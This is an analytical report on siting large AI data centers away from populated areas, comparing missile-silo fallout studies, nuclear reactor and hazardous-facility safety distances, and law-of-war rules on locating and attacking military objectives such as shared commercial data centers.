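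These totals depend heavily on a few assumptions. In the Pentagon's calculations, one attack killed three times as many people in typical March winds as in June winds, because the fallout reached different cities. Explosions at the surface could cause four times as many fallout deaths as explosions in the air. If the two effects multiplied, assuming March winds and surface bursts would give twelve times as many deaths as assuming June winds and air bursts, for the same number of warheads.

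Shelter matters about as much. A shelter's protection factor is the number by which it divides the radiation outside. A basement with earth piled against its walls and windows has a factor of about 20, while the ground floor of an ordinary house has a factor of only about 3. Radiation dose is measured in rem, and about 450 rem in a few days kills half the people exposed. If the fallout outside gives 60 rem an hour, someone outdoors for ten hours receives 600 rem and will almost certainly die, while someone in the basement receives 30 rem and will probably live.

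People would also have to stay inside for a long time. Fallout radiation weakens quickly, by a factor of about 16 for every tenfold increase in time since the explosion, but the dose keeps adding up. Drell and von Hippel calculated that if fallout landed after ten hours, 40 percent of the later dose would still be to come after four days.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) compared government studies from 1974 to 1978 without choosing one as correct. Their estimates of deaths in the first 30 days ranged from 2 million to 20 million for an attack on silos alone, and from 2 million to 22 million for attacks that also included bomber and submarine bases. The lowest estimate was based on the assumption that everyone reached a shelter with a protection factor of at least 25, and the highest on the assumption that people had only the protection of their everyday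 surroundings. If people used existing fallout shelters near them, the estimate was 14 million. The agency considered totals below about 8 million optimistic.

Daugherty and colleagues at Princeton built the first model of this kind outside the government. They simulated almost 3,000 warheads falling on 1,215 nuclear targets, using Defense Department wind data for four months of the year and a range of assumptions about how much radiation people can survive. The whole attack would have killed between 13 million and 34 million people. As a check, they ran the attack on the silos with assumptions close to the Pentagon's and got 4.9 million deaths, near the Pentagon's 5.6 million. The two groups agreed fairly well about the physics, so most of the dispute was about assumptions.

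Their separate results for each type of target are the best available test of what rural placement achieved.

| Target type | Number of targets | Deaths from blast and fire (millions) | Deaths from fallout, including cancers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos and their control centers | 1,116 | 0.1–0.2 | 2.2–14.9 |
| Bomber and tanker bases | 34 | 4.2–6.7 | 0.5–3.6 |
| Naval bases | 16 | 1.0–3.3 | 0.4–4.5 |
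| Command posts, radars and transmitters | 40 | 1.4–4.0 | 0.1–2.4 |

An attack on more than a thousand silo targets would kill at most about 200,000 people by blast and fire, while an attack on 34 air bases, many of them near cities, would kill more than 4 million that way. Placing silos far from cities protected people very well from blast, but fallout from the silo attack could kill more people than the air base attack would from all causes.

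As a precedent for data centers, the silos are better evidence of how distance reduces blast damage than of any settled policy of avoiding cities.

The most detailed recent estimates are by Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear engineer then at Princeton. For Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack*, published in 2023, he and his colleagues simulated an 800-kiloton explosion at each of the 450 remaining silos, using the recorded weather for every day of 2021. They tracked the radioactive dust for 48 hours and combined the doses with data on where people live and how tall their buildings are. The attack would have killed 1.4 million people on average, but 340,000 in the weather of July 1 and 4.6 million in that of December 2.

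These figures are lower than many of the older ones partly because there are fewer silos now and Philippe assumed one warhead for each. He also counted only four days of radiation, which omits some of the later dose. He estimated that the toll could double if people lacked adequate shelter. Because the wind can blow in almost any direction, he found some risk of lethal fallout everywhere in the contiguous United States. Philippe, by then a professor in Madison, told The Daily Cardinal in January 2026 that his results showed people in Wisconsin were at risk, though the state has no missile silos (*UW-Madison MacArthur Fellow warns of nuclear fallout risk*, 2026).

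China faces a similar problem. In *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, Philippe and Stepanov (2023) studied three silo fields that China was building near Yumen, Hami and Ordos, and warned that strikes on them could send lethal fallout downwind.

### The nuclear sponge

By the 1970s Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to hit the silos, while American missile submarines remained very hard to find. The Air Force turned the silos' vulnerability into an argument for keeping them. In 1978 General Lew Allen, its chief of staff, called them "a great sponge" that would absorb Soviet warheads. James Mattis made a similar case at his 2017 confirmation hearing for secretary of defense, telling senators that an enemy would have to use several weapons on each silo.

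Supporters of the silos argue that destroying hundreds of them would take such an enormous attack that no government would try it. If that is true, the silos help to prevent a war. Supporters also argue that, if war came anyway, warheads that hit silos could not hit cities. That would make the people near the silos worse off and people elsewhere safer.

The second claim assumes that the attacker is short of warheads, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union was not. The attack that Daugherty and colleagues simulated would have used only about a third of Soviet strategic warheads. About 6,000 would have remained, and the same group calculated that 100 exploding over the largest cities could kill tens of millions of people. Russia now deploys only around 1,700 strategic warheads, so aiming two at each of 450 silos would use about half of them. The silos would absorb a larger share today, but the remaining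 warheads could still destroy every large American city.

Critics reply that the silos attract warheads that nobody would otherwise fire. Russia would have little reason to aim hundreds of warheads at rural Montana and North Dakota if there were no missiles there. Without the silos, Russia might aim some of those warheads at cities or other bases, as supporters fear, but it might leave others unused or never build them. The fallout estimates also weaken the idea that the silos protect everyone else, because a warhead that hits a silo can still kill people in a city hundreds of kilometers downwind.

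Silos are worth attacking only while they hold missiles, and the Air Force might launch the missiles first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) explains that the United States put the missiles on high alert, ready to launch on warning of an attack, because they had become vulnerable. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so a president would have only minutes to decide, perhaps on the basis of a false alarm. If the president launched in time, the incoming warheads would hit empty silos, but the people nearby would still suffer the blast and fallout.

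### The MX dispute in Nevada and Utah

The MX was a larger missile with ten warheads. To protect it, the Carter administration planned for the Air Force to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in the desert valleys of Nevada and Utah and move them around. The Soviet Union would not be able to tell which shelters were full, so it would have to attack all of them and would waste most of its warheads on empty ones.

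The site had few people and a lot of public land, so it was a good choice by the logic of avoiding cities. Many residents opposed the project. The Press reported in *Church against missile sites* (1981) that opponents said it would take 40 percent of American cement production for three years. Senators Paul Laxalt of Nevada and Jake Garn of Utah obtained U.S. Senate hearings on the plan.

In May 1981 the leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which about two thirds of Utah's population belonged, opposed the MX missile basing plan. Their *First Presidency Statement on Basing of MX Missile* (1981) objected that people in one region would bear "a highly disproportionate share of the burden" if an attack came. The leaders warned that concentrating the missiles "may even invite attack", and that the wind would carry fallout across much of the nation. They also worried about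 scarce water and an influx of tens of thousands of temporary workers. They said they would feel the same about putting so many missiles in any other part of the country.

Utah's governor, Scott Matheson, said that the church's opposition made the government less likely to build the system, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mormon opposition raises more doubt on MX siting*. President Reagan canceled the shelters that October. When a reporter asked whether he had done so because of the church and his friend Laxalt, Reagan said no, according to a transcript at the Reagan Library (1981). He said the shelters would be as vulnerable as the existing silos, because the Soviet Union could build more missiles faster than the United States could build shelters, and just as cheaply. This is also a serious objection to the sponge in general, since an enemy can respond to more targets by building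 more warheads.

Reagan's reason was enough to end the plan even without the church's opposition. But in November 1982 he gave another, saying that the burden on western citizens in water, land and social disruption had "seemed unreasonable" (Reagan Library, 1982). Local opposition probably did matter. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos in Wyoming, which was already a target.

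### Who got a say

Most people near the silos had much less influence than Utah, which had a governor, two senators and a powerful church working on its behalf. In South Dakota, ranchers formed an association to bargain with the government over the price of their land, but they promised not to slow the defense effort. In Montana, Taylor lost in court, then complained without success to a senator and then to the secretary of the Air Force. The Air Force assured him that the silo would be no hazard to life or property but, Hallsell notes, did not mention that it could be a target for Soviet missiles. In November 1960, Taylor advertised his 25,000-acre ranch for sale.

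The silos also brought local benefits. Officials promised Montana thousands of jobs and better roads, and a 1962 study found that about 41 percent of the construction workers came from the state. But these benefits went to the counties with the silos, while fallout could reach people several states away whom nobody had consulted or paid. Rural communities that host AI campuses may face a similar trade of jobs for risk.

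The Air Force now plans to replace all 400 deployed Minutemen with the new Sentinel missile. In March 2023 it published an environmental study of more than 3,000 pages, which covered the effects of things such as new utility corridors and communications towers. Philippe objected that the study left out the greatest danger to the missiles' neighbors, an attack on the silos. He had in mind places such as New Town, North Dakota, on the Fort Berthold Indian Reservation, which has 14 silos within about 32 kilometers.

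In July 2024 the Pentagon raised its cost estimate for the project to about $141 billion, and in 2025 the Air Force said it expected to dig new silos instead of reusing the old ones, mostly on land it already owned. The new construction could have been a chance to reconsider who should live beside these targets. Building on Air Force land is easier, but it leaves the danger with much the same communities that have lived with it since the 1960s.

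## How do safety rules decide how far a hazard must be from people?

Regulators who set safety distances usually imagine an accident, such as a fire, an explosion or a release of poison. They calculate how much harm it would do at each distance, decide how much harm they will tolerate, and keep homes beyond the distance where it falls to that level. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no such calculation when they recommended building large AI data centers far from cities. The American rules for nuclear reactors are a good guide to what such a calculation would involve, because regulators have been revising them since 1950 as engineers found substitutes for distance.

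### From empty land to containment

The first large American reactors had no sealed building to contain radioactive material, so distance was the public's main protection. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes alarm on the Reactor Safeguards Committee, whose experts advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), about a possible explosive runaway reaction at the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the committee's successor, and his colleagues compared running a reactor to making explosives and a virulent poison under one roof.

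The committee's 1950 report, known as WASH-3, gave a rule of thumb for the exclusion area, the land around a reactor where nobody may live. The radius R, in miles, depended on the reactor's thermal power P, meaning the heat it produces, in kilowatts:

R = 0.01 × √P

A large modern reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 3 million kilowatts. The square root of 3 million is about 1,732, which gives a radius of about 17 miles (28 kilometers). The operator would have to keep people off some 940 square miles, an area nearly as big as Rhode Island. Because the radius grows with the square root of the power, doubling the distance allows four times the power, as would be expected if the harm from an accident fell with the square of the distance.

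Few utilities could have bought that much land near their customers. In the early 1950s General Electric proposed getting around this problem by enclosing a prototype submarine reactor near Schenectady, New York, in a steel sphere 225 feet (69 meters) across. Commercial plants used the same principle, usually with a thick containment building of steel or concrete.

Containment makes such a difference because it leaks slowly. In a method published in 1962, AEC staff assumed that an accident would release half the core's iodine into the containment building, and that the building would leak 0.1 percent of its contents a day. At that rate, less than one part in 10,000 of the contents would escape in two hours.

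An early draft of the Atomic Energy Commission's siting rule shows that containment reduced the land an operator had to empty much more than it reduced the recommended distance from a city. For a 1,500-megawatt reactor, the draft gave an exclusion distance of 0.7 miles (1.1 kilometers), compared with 12.2 miles under the 1950 formula, making the exclusion area about 300 times smaller. But the draft also called for the nearest city to be at least 17.7 miles away, farther than the old exclusion radius.

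*Determination of Reactor Exclusion Radii*, a 1958 letter from experts to the AEC's chairman, cautioned that an exclusion distance was not exact, "nor does it buy complete safety in most cases". The distance did lower the dose for people living at the boundary and allow some time to move them.

### The 1962 rule

The AEC issued its reactor site criteria (10 CFR Part 100) in April 1962. They replaced the single circle of the 1950 formula with a scheme based on radiation doses. An applicant had to assume a serious release from the core, the expected leak rate of the containment and the weather at the site, then calculate the dose a person would receive at various distances.

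The exclusion area had to be large enough that a person at its edge for the first two hours of a radioactive release would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid from iodine, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. A low population zone surrounded this area, and authorities could expect to evacuate or shelter its residents. The same limits applied to a person who stayed at the zone's outer edge while the whole radioactive cloud passed.

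The rule also set a population center distance, which required the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people to be at least one and one-third times as far from the reactor as the outer edge of the low population zone. If that edge was 3 miles away, the town had to be at least 4 miles away. Under the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw, very large cities might need more distance because so many people could each receive a small dose. In an early version of the rule, the Atomic Energy Commission explained that evacuating a population center would probably be "neither desirable nor feasible".

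The 25-rem figure is a reference value for comparing sites, not a dose that the government considered acceptable, according to a footnote in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* (2012). Twenty-five rem is about one eighteenth of the dose that kills half the people exposed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the successor to the 1950 committee, had objected to putting any numbers in a formal regulation because it thought nobody had reviewed the data critically enough.

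The rule also allowed an applicant to make up for a poor site with better engineering. Consolidated Edison, New York City's electricity company, relied heavily on this allowance in December 1962, when it applied to build a large reactor in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. Containment had made the exclusion area small enough to fit in a city, but regulators were not ready to rely on it with millions of people nearby. The company withdrew the application in early 1964, after these doubts and local opposition.

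### Counting the neighbors

Dose limits protect a hypothetical individual, so they don't account for how many people live near a reactor. Guidance dating from the 1970s addresses this by considering population density. In the version that a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff paper quotes, density should not exceed 500 people per square mile (about 190 per square kilometer), averaged over any distance out to 20 miles from the reactor.

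That is about 630,000 people within 20 miles, but only 39,000 within 5 miles. A town of 45,000 people 3 miles away could therefore put a site over the guideline even if the rest of the region were empty. The count includes visitors, weighted by the time they spend there. For sites proposed since 1997, eCFR's *Non-seismic siting criteria* also still requires an exclusion area, a low population zone and a population center distance.

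### Shorter distances for new reactors

Developers of small and advanced reactors argue that these rules fit their designs poorly. A reactor containing a hundredth of a large reactor's radioactive material cannot release more than that hundredth, however badly it fails. The Breakthrough Institute's *Advanced Nuclear Needs Modern Siting Regulations* argues for relaxing the population-density criteria and points out that Congress directed the NRC in 2019 to develop risk-based licensing methods.

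The NRC has loosened the criteria in stages. Its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2023) offered an alternative to the 20-mile test, and the final guide, issued the following February, included alternative population criteria (NRC, 2024). Under the draft's alternative, an applicant finds the distance at which a person could receive 1 rem over the month after an accident, doubles it, and applies the limit of 500 people per square mile only within that radius. If the dose falls to 1 rem half a mile from the reactor, the limit applies within 1 mile, an area that could hold about 1,600 people. A big city just outside that radius would not count in this test, though the other siting criteria would still apply.

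In March 2026 the NRC added separate rules for advanced reactors, called Part 53. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Population-related considerations*, the 25-rem limits remain, but an applicant who cannot meet the population center distance may instead compare the site's risks and benefits to society. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) attributes the change to these reactors' smaller footprint and lower chance of releasing radioactive material. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the option could matter for plants that serve data centers near population centers.

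The NRC proposed in July 2026 to offer similar flexibility under its older siting rules. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would keep the preference for thinly populated areas but permit denser ones if a comparison of societal risks and benefits justifies them. The agency has yet to write the guidance for that comparison. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that public comments closed on August 31. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC had finalized under the same executive order.

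Supporters of relaxing the rules can point out that the dose calculations are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that a person at the fence stands in the middle of the radioactive plume for two hours without taking cover. The NRC estimates that the highest dose anyone received from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which badly damaged the core, was about 0.1 rem.

The 2011 Fukushima accident is the obvious argument against siting reactors closer to people. Three reactors melted down, radioactive material escaped their containment, and the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers to leave. Many of the new reactor designs also have little operating history. When the Atomic Energy Commission announced its original siting guides, it said that regulators might apply them more conservatively to novel and unproven reactors. Proposals for novel reactors now often include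 a request for less distance.

ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supports the July proposal overall but identifies a gap. The proposal sorts reactors by the radiation dose that would reach the site boundary if their safety systems did not work. The draft guidance explains how to treat a loss of cooling but is less clear about a sudden surge in the nuclear reaction, which could be much worse in some very small reactors. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, asked the NRC to keep enough guardrails to protect health and the environment.

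The case for shorter distances is strongest when a reactor contains too little radioactive material to do much harm far away, and weaker when it rests on safety systems that have never faced a serious accident. Comparing risks with benefits to society also raises a question of fairness, since a reactor's customers may live far from the people who bear the risk.

### Explosives, gas and chemicals

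The rules for storing explosives use a simpler formula. The US military's inhabited-building distance, which separates stored explosives from homes, is in feet about 40 times the cube root of the explosives' weight in pounds. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, so 1,000 pounds requires about 400 feet (120 meters). Doubling the distance allows eight times the weight, because the energy of a blast spreads through a volume.

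At that distance, an ordinary house could still suffer damage worth about a fifth of its replacement cost, and flying glass could injure the occupants. The formula covers only blast. If the explosion could throw dangerous fragments, the military generally requires at least 1,250 feet (380 meters) for anything over 450 pounds, about three times the blast distance in this example.

Liquefied natural gas is natural gas cooled to a liquid for storage. A spill can burn in a pool or evaporate into a cloud that catches fire elsewhere, and regulators consider both hazards. Long-standing federal rules require the operator or a government to control the land where the heat from a fire would exceed set limits. Heat at one of these limits, about 5 kilowatts per square meter, can burn bare skin in around half a minute. The operator must also show that vapor would thin to half the concentration at which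 it could ignite before reaching land where others could build. The operator can meet both requirements by acquiring more land or building dikes that keep a spill small. In 1979, Congress told regulators to consider "the need to encourage remote siting" of liquefied natural gas terminals, but it set no minimum distance.

Chemical plants vary too much for one distance formula. The European Union's Seveso III Directive requires governments to maintain "appropriate safety distances" between dangerous plants and homes, but lets them decide what is appropriate. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive often draws three zones around a plant, with boundaries where a person's yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose of poison, heat or blast is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million. It typically advises against ordinary housing in the innermost zone, schools in the inner two, and large hospitals in all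 three.

### Homes that arrive later

Homes can spread close to a hazardous site within a few decades of its opening. The fertilizer plant in West, Texas, stood among open fields when it opened in 1962. The town then grew toward it, adding an apartment complex, a nursing home and schools. In 2013 ammonium nitrate at the plant exploded and killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The explosion wrecked the apartments and the nursing home.

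In Britain, local authorities consult the safety regulator before they approve new buildings near a plant. The Air Force bought easements, or limited rights over other people's land, that forbid homes within about 1,200 feet of its Minuteman silos. Ranchers can still farm there. The distance is meant to limit the harm from an accidental explosion and is much too short to protect anyone from an attack on the silo.

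American reactor operators control only the exclusion area, so they cannot stop people from moving in beyond it. The NRC's population density guideline applies when the agency approves a site and for about five years afterward, but a reactor may run for 80 years. Under the NRC's 2026 proposal, some reactors could eventually apply to run for as long as 120. A data center's owner would also be unable to stop people from moving in beyond the land it controls.

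### Applying the method to a data center

Data centers have things that burn, though most contain nothing as dangerous as a reactor core. Many keep diesel for backup generators, which use very roughly 70 gallons to produce a megawatt-hour. A 100-megawatt site that stored enough for a full day would have about 170,000 gallons (640,000 liters). Diesel is hard to ignite but burns for a long time once alight. The heat from a fire falls roughly with the square of the distance, so someone 400 meters away receives about a sixteenth as much as someone 100 meters away. The wind carries smoke much farther.

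Lithium-ion batteries can also burn for days and give off toxic gases, and in a closed room those gases can explode. In January 2025, a fire at a large battery storage plant in Moss Landing, California, led the authorities to evacuate more than 1,000 people. AI campuses use batteries for backup and to smooth sudden changes in power demand, though often on a smaller scale.

Gas could be a bigger danger at a campus that generates its own electricity. US pipeline regulators use a formula to estimate how far a fire from a ruptured gas pipe would reach. The distance in feet is 0.69 times the pipe's diameter in inches times the square root of its pressure in pounds per square inch. For a 24-inch pipe at 1,000 pounds per square inch, that is about 520 feet (160 meters). Some gas plants also store ammonia to clean their exhaust, and a large leak could poison people beyond that distance.

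These figures are only illustrations, and a real assessment would need the quantities and layout at a particular site. They suggest that fuel and gas could justify a buffer of several hundred meters, and toxic smoke or ammonia perhaps a few kilometers. They don't justify building a data center 50 kilometers from a city, and no buffer would reduce service harm.

A reactor on the campus would change this, because an attack could then endanger people much farther away. Under the new rules, the reactor might also stand closer to a town than an older one could. A developer choosing a remote site to protect civilians would have to consider the power plant as carefully as the computers.

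### What accident rules leave out

Every distance in these rules is measured from the hazard. This works for an explosives store because the explosion can only happen at the store. A weapon aimed at a data center, however, may miss and explode somewhere else. If air defenses intercept it, debris may fall on people who live nowhere near the target. A neighborhood could therefore be well outside any sensible fire or blast distance and still be in danger from stray weapons and falling debris.

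Accident planners also usually assume a single event, after which firefighters and ambulances can respond. An attacker may strike again while they are there, or damage the roads and water supply they need. Repeated attacks could destroy barriers that would survive a single attack, such as the dike around a fuel tank.

American regulators do not require reactors to be designed to withstand enemy attacks. In the 1960s a Florida resident, Paul Siegel, objected to plans for two reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami, arguing that they would be vulnerable to attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission responded with a 1967 rule that applicants need not design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, reasoning that national defense was the government's job. A federal court upheld this approach in 1968. Reactor operators must defend against some kinds of sabotage, but a reactor's distance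 from a town does not reflect an estimate of how far a foreign missile might miss its target.

Probability is even harder to carry over. Under draft guidance that the ACRS reviewed, the NRC would generally not require assessment of events expected to start less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Engineers can estimate such frequencies for equipment failures, partly because the chance that a pipe breaks doesn't depend on how many people live nearby. The chance of an earthquake or flood depends on the site, but not on how many people live around it. An attacker, however, chooses where to strike and may prefer a site because few people live nearby. A planner can therefore calculate how many people an attack would hurt at each of two sites, but can't assume that the attack is equally likely at both.

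### What a siting standard would have to specify

A government that wanted to turn the advice on data centers into a rule would have to decide what kind of event the distance should protect people from. For a fuel fire, it could use existing methods, which would probably give a fairly short distance. For an attack, it would have to assume how far from the target a weapon or its debris might land. That would depend on the attacker's weapons and the country's own defenses, and both could change long before the data center closed.

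A data center standard would also need a limit on the harm it allows, because a distance that prevents deaths from blast will not prevent broken windows. A limit for one person does not control how many people are at risk, so the reactor rules combine dose limits with a count of the surrounding population. A data center standard could similarly limit heat and blast near the site and population density over a wider area. The NRC's figure of 500 people per square mile would be a poor model, because the agency chose it for a radioactive release that could spread over many miles.

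On a large campus, it matters where the distance is measured from, because the fuel tanks or power plant may be much closer to homes than the computers are, and a rival might attack any of them. The standard would have to say whether construction workers and people in temporary housing count as neighbors, since they may outnumber the permanent residents. It would also have to give somebody the power to block new homes within that distance, by owning the land, buying easements or controlling planning permission.

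Developers would ask for exceptions, as reactor companies have. Some would have good reasons, such as little fuel on site and strong fire barriers. But better engineering does less to justify an exception when the danger is a missile that misses the data center. A containment building can keep a reactor's radioactive material from reaching a town, while a fire barrier at a data center can't protect a house a kilometer away from a stray missile.

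## Does the law of war require likely targets to be kept away from civilians?

The law of war requires governments to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas as far as feasible. This duty covers an AI data center only if it is a military objective, and a commercial training campus with no military customer probably isn't one. The law therefore gives limited support to the siting advice of Hendrycks and colleagues, who worry most about the sites that train the most advanced models.

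### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 52, armed forces may attack only military objectives, and every other object is civilian. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying, capturing or disabling it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. For data centers, lawyers look mainly at use, meaning what the building does now, and purpose, meaning its intended future use.

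An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. This proportionality test contains no numbers, so two conscientious commanders could disagree about how many deaths a given advantage would justify. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets would give a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that puts civilians in least danger.

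Article 58 also gives the defender duties, which lawyers call passive precautions. A party to a conflict must, "to the maximum extent feasible", try to move civilians away from military objectives, "avoid locating military objectives within or near densely populated areas", and take other necessary steps to protect civilians. The second duty, in Article 58(b), is the closest the law of war comes to the siting advice, but it is much vaguer than the rules for reactors because it sets no distance or population density. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Principle of precautions* explains "feasible" as what is practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A government could argue, for example, that no remote site had enough power.

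Article 51(7) separately forbids using civilians to shield a target. The ban on human shields applies in every armed conflict, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Rule 97. Human Shields*. A government that put a military data center in a city because the land was convenient might breach Article 58(b). If it chose the city to deter an enemy from bombing the building, it would be using the residents as shields, although that intention would be hard for outsiders to prove. Either way, the attacker would still have to count the residents in its proportionality test.

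Under Article 56, governments must try to avoid putting military objectives near nuclear power stations, which discourages building a military data center with its own reactor. But the article also generally forbids attacking military objectives near a nuclear power station if the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, so a data center there would be harder to attack lawfully.

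### Which governments are bound, and when

China has been a party to the Protocol since 1983. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. In a war between the United States and China, both sides would instead have to follow customary law, which binds states because they generally observe it out of a sense of legal obligation.

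Most of the rules above are probably customary. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says that every state must follow the rules on distinguishing civilian from military targets, proportionality and precautions. The ICRC's list of customary rules, reproduced in *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts), includes the duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks and the duty on locating military objectives. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (Jensen, 2017) notes that in 2000 the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found Articles 57 and 58 to be customary, partly because no state seemed to contest them.

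The United States has disputed some details. In its 2015 law of war manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law required attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a normally civilian object was civilian. It argued that the presumption encouraged defenders to mix military objectives with civilians. In the current manual, the Pentagon tells commanders to presume that an object is protected unless their information indicates otherwise.

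It is less clear whether the siting duty applies in peacetime, when governments and companies decide where to build, because Article 58 addresses "the Parties to the conflict". According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Jensen quotes, governments should take some of the article's measures "already in peacetime", such as preventing the construction of certain buildings in particular places. But the commentary also says that, strictly speaking, the article applies only to parties to a conflict. McKenzie and Massingham, in *Taking care against the computer*, point out that defenders of digital infrastructure must do most of this work in advance. That is true of a campus that takes years to build, but a practical need to act early doesn't create a legal duty to do so.

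Past findings of a breach don't settle the question. An international inquiry found that South Ossetian fighters had clearly violated the siting duty by firing from homes in the city of Tskhinvali during the war in Georgia. Firing from homes during a war is very different from approving a commercial building years before one. Jensen wants defenders to be held criminally responsible for failing to take feasible precautions, which would make the duty harder to ignore.

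The rules for attackers would apply from the first missile. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (Just Security, March 2026) that Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain itself started an armed conflict with those countries. A missile strike under MAIM would do the same, so the attacker would immediately have to show that its target was a military objective. By then it would be too late for the defender to move the data center.

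### A data center that only the military uses

Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept (2026) that an enemy may lawfully target a data center used "solely or primarily for military applications". He said this includes centers that support the Pentagon's main cloud computing program, whose contractors are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

The siting duty clearly covers such a building, at least in wartime. The Intercept reports that Microsoft serves two Pentagon-only cloud regions from data centers in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, and that Oracle has Pentagon-only facilities in Chicago and Phoenix. These locations are too broad to show how many people live next to the buildings. If many do, the Pentagon should be able to explain why it couldn't feasibly have used a less populated site.

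Lawyers disagree about how much military advantage an attacker gains by destroying data that the military has also stored elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one copy still gives a definite military advantage, though a smaller one, which would justify less harm to civilians. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, suggest that destroying a single server might not offer enough advantage if the same information is stored in several places. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) says that an attacker should assess the advantage without regard to backups. If Alcala and Nasu are right, a military could weaken the legal case for attacking any one of its data centers by storing copies of its data in others, but under UNIDIR's approach the copies would make no difference.

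### A commercial cloud with military and civilian customers

Most of the 2026 debate concerns commercial data centers that armed forces share with banks, hospitals and other civilian customers. It began after Iranian drones struck Amazon sites in the Gulf that March.

Klonowska and Schmitt say that a company's building can be lawfully targeted only if that building serves military operations or is almost certain to, so a military contract with the company isn't enough. They add that the United States generally requires contractors to keep its data in the country or on US bases, and that no public evidence shows that any military used the Gulf sites. If no military was using the sites or about to use them, the strikes were unlawful.

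Attackers must also establish a data center's military role before they fire. Iranian state television said the purpose of the strikes was to "identify" the centers' role in supporting enemy forces, which would reverse the required order. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) explains that verification is hard because cloud companies move work between sites and outsiders can't see which data or programs a given building is handling. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the companies often don't know. Without that knowledge, a company can't easily assure an enemy or nearby residents that the military isn't using a particular building.

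Once armed forces use a building in a way that meets both conditions, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. Lawyers disagree about the civilian equipment inside. Suppose an army rents a tenth of the servers, and hospitals and banks rent the rest. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker can ignore damage to the civilian servers if it can't hit the military ones separately. The ICRC holds that the attacker must include the civilian servers in the proportionality test and try to spare them. Under both views, the attacker must count harm to people inside the building and in nearby homes.

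Moffett and Travers go further than the ICRC in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article on the law blog Opinio Juris. They say the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers, and that even military use may not make a strike lawful, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers. They are right that a data center starts out as a civilian object. But a bomb aimed at a building that an army is using has a specific military target, so the harder question is usually whether the civilian harm would be excessive. They also argue that it often would be, since data centers may run software for water, transport and hospitals. This argument is stronger, but it depends on what a particular site does.

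SMEX, a digital rights organization that works in the Middle East and North Africa, says that data centers should not be lawful targets. It also urges governments and companies to take precautions so that the centers "do not become lawful targets", which implies that some could. UNIDIR accepts that a shared center may already be a lawful target. This disagreement gives people living beside such a center good reason not to rely on the law to prevent an attack.

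### Must governments separate military from civilian computing?

Separating military and civilian customers would avoid much of this dispute. It may also protect civilians more than moving a shared building would, because military use can make the computers a hospital relies on a target wherever they are.

Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways for a government to meet its duty of passive precautions. It can keep military work out of commercial data centers, as South Korea did by building a dedicated defense center. When North Korea attacked that center in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. If a government needs commercial providers, it can have them put military systems in physically separate facilities. If it can't do that, it can at least keep military work away from buildings that support critical services such as health care and banking.

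Moffett and Travers think governments have a duty to physically separate military and civilian computing. They compare a shared data center to a munitions factory in a residential area, which they say the law prohibits. But Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires governments to avoid such locations only as far as feasible. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions include strict physical separation. Buzatu recommends separation where feasible and strict compartments within shared systems elsewhere.

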